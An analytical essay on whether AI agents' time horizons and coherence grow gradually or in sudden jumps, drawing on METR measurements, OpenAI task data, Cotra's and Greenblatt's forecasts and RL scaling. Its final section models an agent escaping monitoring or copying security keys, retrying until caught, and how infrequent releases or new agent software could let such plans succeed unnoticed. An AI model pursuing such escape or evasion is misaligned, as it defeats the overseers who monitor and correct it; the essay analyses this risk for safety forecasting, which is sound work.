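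METR's time horizons don't resolve the dispute. Mythos followed Claude Opus 4.6 by about two months, so a 3.6-month doubling time predicts a horizon of nearly 18 hours. METR's estimate of about 16 hours therefore shows no jump. But METR couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours, so a model capable of 50-hour tasks might have received a similar estimate.

### Progress on real work

OpenAI's records of its own research show how agents do on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI reports success on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, measured by how long a person would need. Fitting METR's curve to these two groups, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough time horizon:

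| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two groups of tasks are a weak basis for fitting a curve, especially for the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than the shortest tasks in either group. Still, optimists and sceptics can both find support in the same data.

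Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the sceptical case. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores to METR's tasks gives horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project can work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

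Other evidence supports the claim that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. METR's original paper found that models did much worse on messier tasks, and METR's later work found that performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

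Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted, based on OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October. This claim is less secure, because four months is short and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Agents' working time rose from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 such days, so the mix of tasks could easily have changed. If people now delegate harder or vaguer work, success rates will understate the improvement.

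A high success threshold is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the result depends on how many of them there are.

Success also varies greatly by type of work. Agents completed 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation. A single time horizon for research work averages over these differences.

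### Measuring coherence directly

None of these series separates coherence from skill. Vending-Bench comes closer because each decision in its simulated business is easy. Even so, every model sometimes lost track of the business in 2025.

Profit alone would be a poor measure of whether models have become more coherent since then, because a newer model could earn more by setting better prices while breaking down just as often. It would be more useful to record how many runs of each model ended in a breakdown and how far into the run it happened. If breakdowns came steadily later with each generation, coherence would be growing gradually, while a sudden end to them from one generation to the next would be good evidence of a step.

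The "Hot Mess" study by Hägele and colleagues can't supply such a series, because it measures inconsistency between attempts, not drift within one. Its formula is:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

This measure would also be a misleading record of progress. Suppose a model passes a test with probability p, and the error is the squared distance from a pass. The squared bias is then (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 60% becomes six times as "incoherent" because it fails less consistently.

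### The effect of environments

A new model usually differs from the last in its size, pre-training, training environments and the software that runs it as an agent, so a rise in its time horizon reflects the combined effect of these changes. To isolate the effect of the environments, a company would have to train copies of one model on different sets of environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then test each copy on tasks of many lengths.

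No public series does this for frontier models. METR saw Anthropic's metrics on reinforcement learning and its training compute in each domain. These might have helped separate the causes, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data.

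## Would the environment bottleneck keep gains in coherence gradual?

Without a direct measurement of what environments contribute, forecasts about coherence rely on more general arguments. These often conflate the claim that a shortage of good environments slows progress with the claims that it makes progress smoother and prevents jumps. A shortage can slow progress without doing either of the other two.

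### Slow growth can end in a jump

Suppose better algorithms and more computing would let a company double its models' time horizon every three months if it had unlimited environments. Its actual supply supports a doubling only every six months, and the horizon can't exceed what the supply supports. After a year, the company learns to generate all the environments it needs. These invented figures are in hours of human work:

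| Month | Unlimited environments | Shortage ends at once after month 12 | Shortage eases after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| 18 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The shortage slows growth for a year, and growth looks steady during that time. The horizon then rises eightfold in three months. In the last column, the horizon that the supply supports grows fourfold every three months after month 12, so the model takes six months to catch up.

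The jump in coherence can happen only if improvements that models can't yet use pile up while environments are scarce, and the scarcity then ends quickly. Anyone who thinks the bottleneck prevents such jumps has to rule out at least one of these conditions.

### Environments arrive one domain at a time

Companies build or buy environments for one kind of work at a time, and models improve most at the work they practise. Overall ability should therefore grow through many small additions. Dwarkesh Patel describes the process this way in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where a supply chain of companies teaches models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. A commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt's September 2025 essay, said that contest programming came first because its tasks are well defined and AI companies employ experts in it. The commenter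 said that work in messy codebases came next, and predicted that spreadsheets and slides would follow once the companies had hired people who knew that work.

The argument depends on averaging. If 24 kinds of work each have one fourfold jump over two years, with one jump each month, the geometric average rises by 6% a month. Someone who does only one kind of work still sees a fourfold jump.

The averaging argument works well for knowledge of particular software but less well for coherence. Keeping notes and abandoning a failing plan are useful in almost any long task, so a model that learned these skills properly in one domain might improve in many at once. In the transfer experiments described earlier, gains carried over mainly between related kinds of computer work, which gives the averaging argument some support for now.

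Patel also suggests that if a model could learn on the job, as people do, it wouldn't have to train for each application in advance, and the supply of environments would matter much less.

### Longer tasks cost more

If the cost of training rises in proportion to task length and budgets grow at a steady rate, the length of task a company can afford should also grow at a steady rate. Ajeya Cotra built an early form of this idea into *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which estimated when AI might transform the economy. Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. It multiplies the cost of training:

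training compute = compute per second of experience × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples

If one second of experience is enough, the effective horizon is 1. If an eight-hour day is needed, the effective horizon is 28,800, and training the same model on the same number of samples takes 28,800 times as much compute. Cotra considered effective horizons from about a second to many years and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

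Companies reduce the compute they need by pre-training on text, where every token provides feedback, and then adding reinforcement learning on longer tasks. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. This fits strict proportionality between compute and time horizons, but probably by coincidence, since companies weren't yet training much on long attempts. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons grew much faster without a matching acceleration in compute.

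Cotra's definition still holds. The effective horizon depends on how soon useful feedback arrives, so it can be far shorter than the task if skills carry over from short tasks or if training can credit individual steps. But the assumption that a model needs a month of experience per sample to learn month-long tasks looks wrong.

Cotra has since come to expect much faster progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

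Some readers of Greenblatt's essay on Redwood Research's blog still expected cost to be a severe limit. One thought Greenblatt's estimate of $10 to $1,000 of computing per hard software task was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might involve around 10,000 attempts. But a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks, whereas Greenblatt's figure is for a single task. Another reader asked how an environment could capture a job that involves real people over a long period. This objection is stronger because cheaper computing wouldn't solve it.

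Rising costs are a good reason to expect slower progress, but they make progress smooth only if companies also find savings at a steady rate. A single new method could cut costs suddenly.

### Returns to training compute diminish

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord uses OpenAI's charts to make another argument for gradual gains. On the chart for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. The chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Letting o1 reason for longer raised accuracy from 20% to 80% with only 100 times as much compute per question.

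Early gains were cheap because companies started with little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, doing ten times as much raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before this kind of growth became too expensive.

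However, diminishing returns on a test score don't imply diminishing growth in task length. Raising a score from 33% to 66% changes the odds of success from 1:2 to 2:1, a fourfold gain. In METR's formula, with the slope that fits GPT-5, a fourfold gain in odds at every task length makes the time horizon five to six times as long. Nobody has shown that agentic tasks respond to training as AIME did. If they do, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.4, so steady exponential growth in compute could produce steady exponential growth in task length.

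Ord's curve also describes only one training method on one kind of problem. It may be flat partly because answers get longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. Better environments or shorter attempts could make the curve steeper. METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration suggests that improvements not captured by this curve can be large.

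### Would good environments release a backlog?

In 2025, some people argued that AI companies had greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning but had run it on poor environments, because good ones were hard to obtain quickly. They expected models to make up the lost progress all at once when good environments became available.

Greenblatt wrote the September 2025 essay to answer this, and argued that better environments were already part of the trend:

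- Steady progress has always come from many separate advances, and several of them looked large enough to company insiders to break the trend.
- Better environments probably caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.
- When companies put more effort into environments, they take it from other work that was nearly as useful.

Better environments should therefore help keep progress on trend, and without them progress would slow down. Greenblatt gave a similar answer to people who thought companies were making mistakes in their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they fixed them. He argued that companies will probably always make mistakes at the newest scale, and that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

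Greenblatt considered jumps possible, and counted about two advances in 20 years that broke the trend massively. These were large-scale deep learning, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and perhaps the scaling of text pre-training, starting with GPT-1. One such advance every 10 years gives an 18% chance of another in any two-year period. Greenblatt also found rates of one every 7 years and one every 20 years reasonable, which give chances of about 25% and 10%.

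Commenters objected to different parts of the argument. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took over two years. By analogy, companies might not do large-scale reinforcement learning well until 2026 or 2027. Another commenter compared Greenblatt's reasoning to the theory that market prices already reflect all known information, and doubted that it applied to companies with too few people and too few ways to test ideas. A third noted that METR's trend was noisy and covered only about two years, though this commenter thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up.

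The objection about people seems the strongest, because Greenblatt's third premise assumes that companies can move effort to wherever it is most useful. But Greenblatt also thinks companies can buy chips much faster than good environments, which weakens that premise because unused potential could then build up.

Later evidence fits a delayed benefit better than a single leap. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have accelerated later because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there. If so, the backlog led to a faster rate of progress. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR disagrees about the cause. It accepts that new data or a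 research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but thinks neither can explain why it has lasted.

Some evidence also points to a jump. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off gain in performance in addition to a trend two to three times as steep. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, followed by a return to doubling every seven, would leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

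### Models that build their own environments

A model that could build good environments would remove the shortage, and training on those environments would produce a model that builds better ones. The argument for a jump adds that this cycle starts at a critical level of ability.

Greenblatt replied that models will help people build mediocre environments well before models can build good ones on their own, so the effect should grow gradually, as in the last column of the opening example. Greenblatt roughly guessed that models would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build environments mostly autonomously, and that they might reach it in about three years.

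Commenters thought this gave too little weight to automation. One suggested that Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive video worlds, might already make game environments for much less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time. Greenblatt answered that software engineering was what mattered and that Genie was irrelevant to it.

Models may reach Greenblatt's threshold early. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to 24 hours in early 2027. But in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 29% of the company's tasks that involved building environments, so a long horizon on METR's tasks may not be enough.

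Gradual gains from automation can also precede a sudden jump. Thomas Kwa, who analysed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, discusses how a strict bottleneck limits total output however fast everything else becomes. Suppose checking takes half the work of making an environment, and only people can do it. Making the other half instant would at most double the supply. If models then learned to check reliably, the supply could suddenly grow far more. Checking is also the part that current generators do worst, so years of modest gains from automation wouldn't rule out a later jump.

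*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies the feedback argument to AI research as a whole. If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, software improvements must be arriving two to three times as fast, because the growth of training compute hasn't sped up. If researchers' labour and experimental compute contribute equally to those improvements, AI must have multiplied the labour by four to nine, the square of the software speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

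The same reasoning makes the feedback harder to sustain, since AI has to add ever more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra writes that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Such growth could be smooth from week to week and still be a step change from one model generation to the next.

### Persistence through repairing errors

Barnett and colleagues expect broad training to produce general abilities, and persistence could be one of them. A model wouldn't need to be nearly perfect to become persistent, as long as it could notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task:

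| Share of errors repaired | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 140 |
| 60% | 170 |
| 70% | 230 |
| 80% | 350 |
| 90% | 690 |
| 100% | No limit |

Equal improvements in a model's ability to repair its mistakes produce larger and larger gains in the length of task it can complete. Smooth progress in repair could therefore make coherence grow very quickly near the end.

Greenblatt thinks this is already happening with software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and require few new ideas (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). An agent can write its own tests for these tasks and keep improving the program against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon for such tasks was between a month and several years as of 1 March. That was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas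 Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times as long.

In two very large software projects, Greenblatt's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable. The agents chose poor priorities, tended to stop too early and needed reminders, but repeated checking kept these mistakes from ruining the projects. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, they made a few days to just over a week of progress.

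These are one person's tests on undisclosed tasks, and some of the agents' persistence came from the software that managed them. Still, the tests are good evidence that task length can grow very quickly where agents can check their own work. They also suggest that this growth can be limited to one kind of work. Greenblatt finds that models have poor judgement in many domains, that their judgement improves much more slowly than their general ability as agents, and that it doesn't yet transfer well between domains.

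### What Greenblatt now expects

The 2025 essay extrapolated that in about three years, models would complete half of easily checked, month-long tasks. By Greenblatt's later estimate, they could do this for many software tasks within six months. The extrapolation was far off, but that doesn't show that better environments pushed progress above the trend. Greenblatt mainly credits how easy the tasks are to check, which helps companies train models and lets agents correct themselves.

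Greenblatt's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but later expected it to be noticeably faster.

Greenblatt remained cautious about how much AI was speeding up research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast a few months later. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Greenblatt again put the real figure at around 1.6 when Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive with Mythos. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate of about 2. Greenblatt then helped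 Cotra with the modelling for the November essay on feedback.

### A better way to assign credit

A new training algorithm could make every existing environment more useful at once, and a company could adopt it without building new ones. This would satisfy both conditions for a sudden jump in coherence.

The efficiency gain would have to be enormous, though. AgentPRM's developers reported needing an eighth as many samples. If that were equivalent to eight times the compute, it would only about double the time horizon, by the rough conversion from Ord's figures. That is around four months of progress at the recent pace. Lengthening the horizon eightfold would take a gain of more than 200-fold.

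The conversion doesn't apply to tasks that a model always fails. A method that could learn from partial progress in failed attempts might make thousands of these tasks useful. But builders often discard them because they can't tell which are broken, so there may be few left for such a method to use.

Greenblatt's essay considers a similar case. After an OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, some people expected the company's methods for checking answers to speed up progress everywhere. Greenblatt guessed that they would add less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering, and noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same advance. One company's breakthrough changes the overall trend less when rivals can get similar results in other ways.

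### Can danger jump when capability doesn't?

Some harmful plans work only if an agent completes them. Half of a plan to escape monitoring may achieve nothing, for example, whereas copying half of a company's security keys may still achieve something. The table shows an agent's chance of completing a plan that takes 100 hours of human work, both if errors occur at a constant rate and if success instead follows the flatter curve that METR measured for GPT-5. The last column uses the constant error rate and assumes the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught, with a 10% chance of being caught after each failure.

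| Time horizon | Constant error rate | METR's curve | Succeeds before being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 hours | 0.4% | 16% | 4% |
| 25 hours | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| 50 hours | 25% | 36% | 77% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 50% | 91% |

With a constant error rate, two doublings of the time horizon raise the chance of success before detection from 4% to 77%. Those doublings would take about seven months at the recent pace. The danger grows more gradually on METR's curve, but it also starts earlier, because a model with a short horizon can already complete some long tasks.

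One commenter on Greenblatt's essay described a similar threshold at work. The commenter recalled that an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet felt like a step change because it was the first model that could reliably write routine code. Later improvements felt smaller to the commenter because the routine code was already good enough and nobody trusted the models with the most sensitive parts.

Failed attempts would also alert developers to the danger. At a horizon of 12.5 hours, the agent in the table would fail about 255 times for each success, so developers would almost certainly catch it before it succeeded. If the next model they tested had a horizon of 50 hours, they would miss the period when failures are most common.

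Infrequent releases can cause such gaps. Todd calculates that Mythos delivered about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the gain could be temporary if Anthropic used more compute than its usual trend would predict, though the article's rough estimate of that compute is in line with the industry trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

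By November, Anthropic had trained three further models for internal use, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Better software for running agents can have the same effect without a new model. Greenblatt expects relatively simple improvements in such software to make current models much more useful on very large tasks. A model that passed its safety tests with one set of tools could then carry out much longer plans with another.
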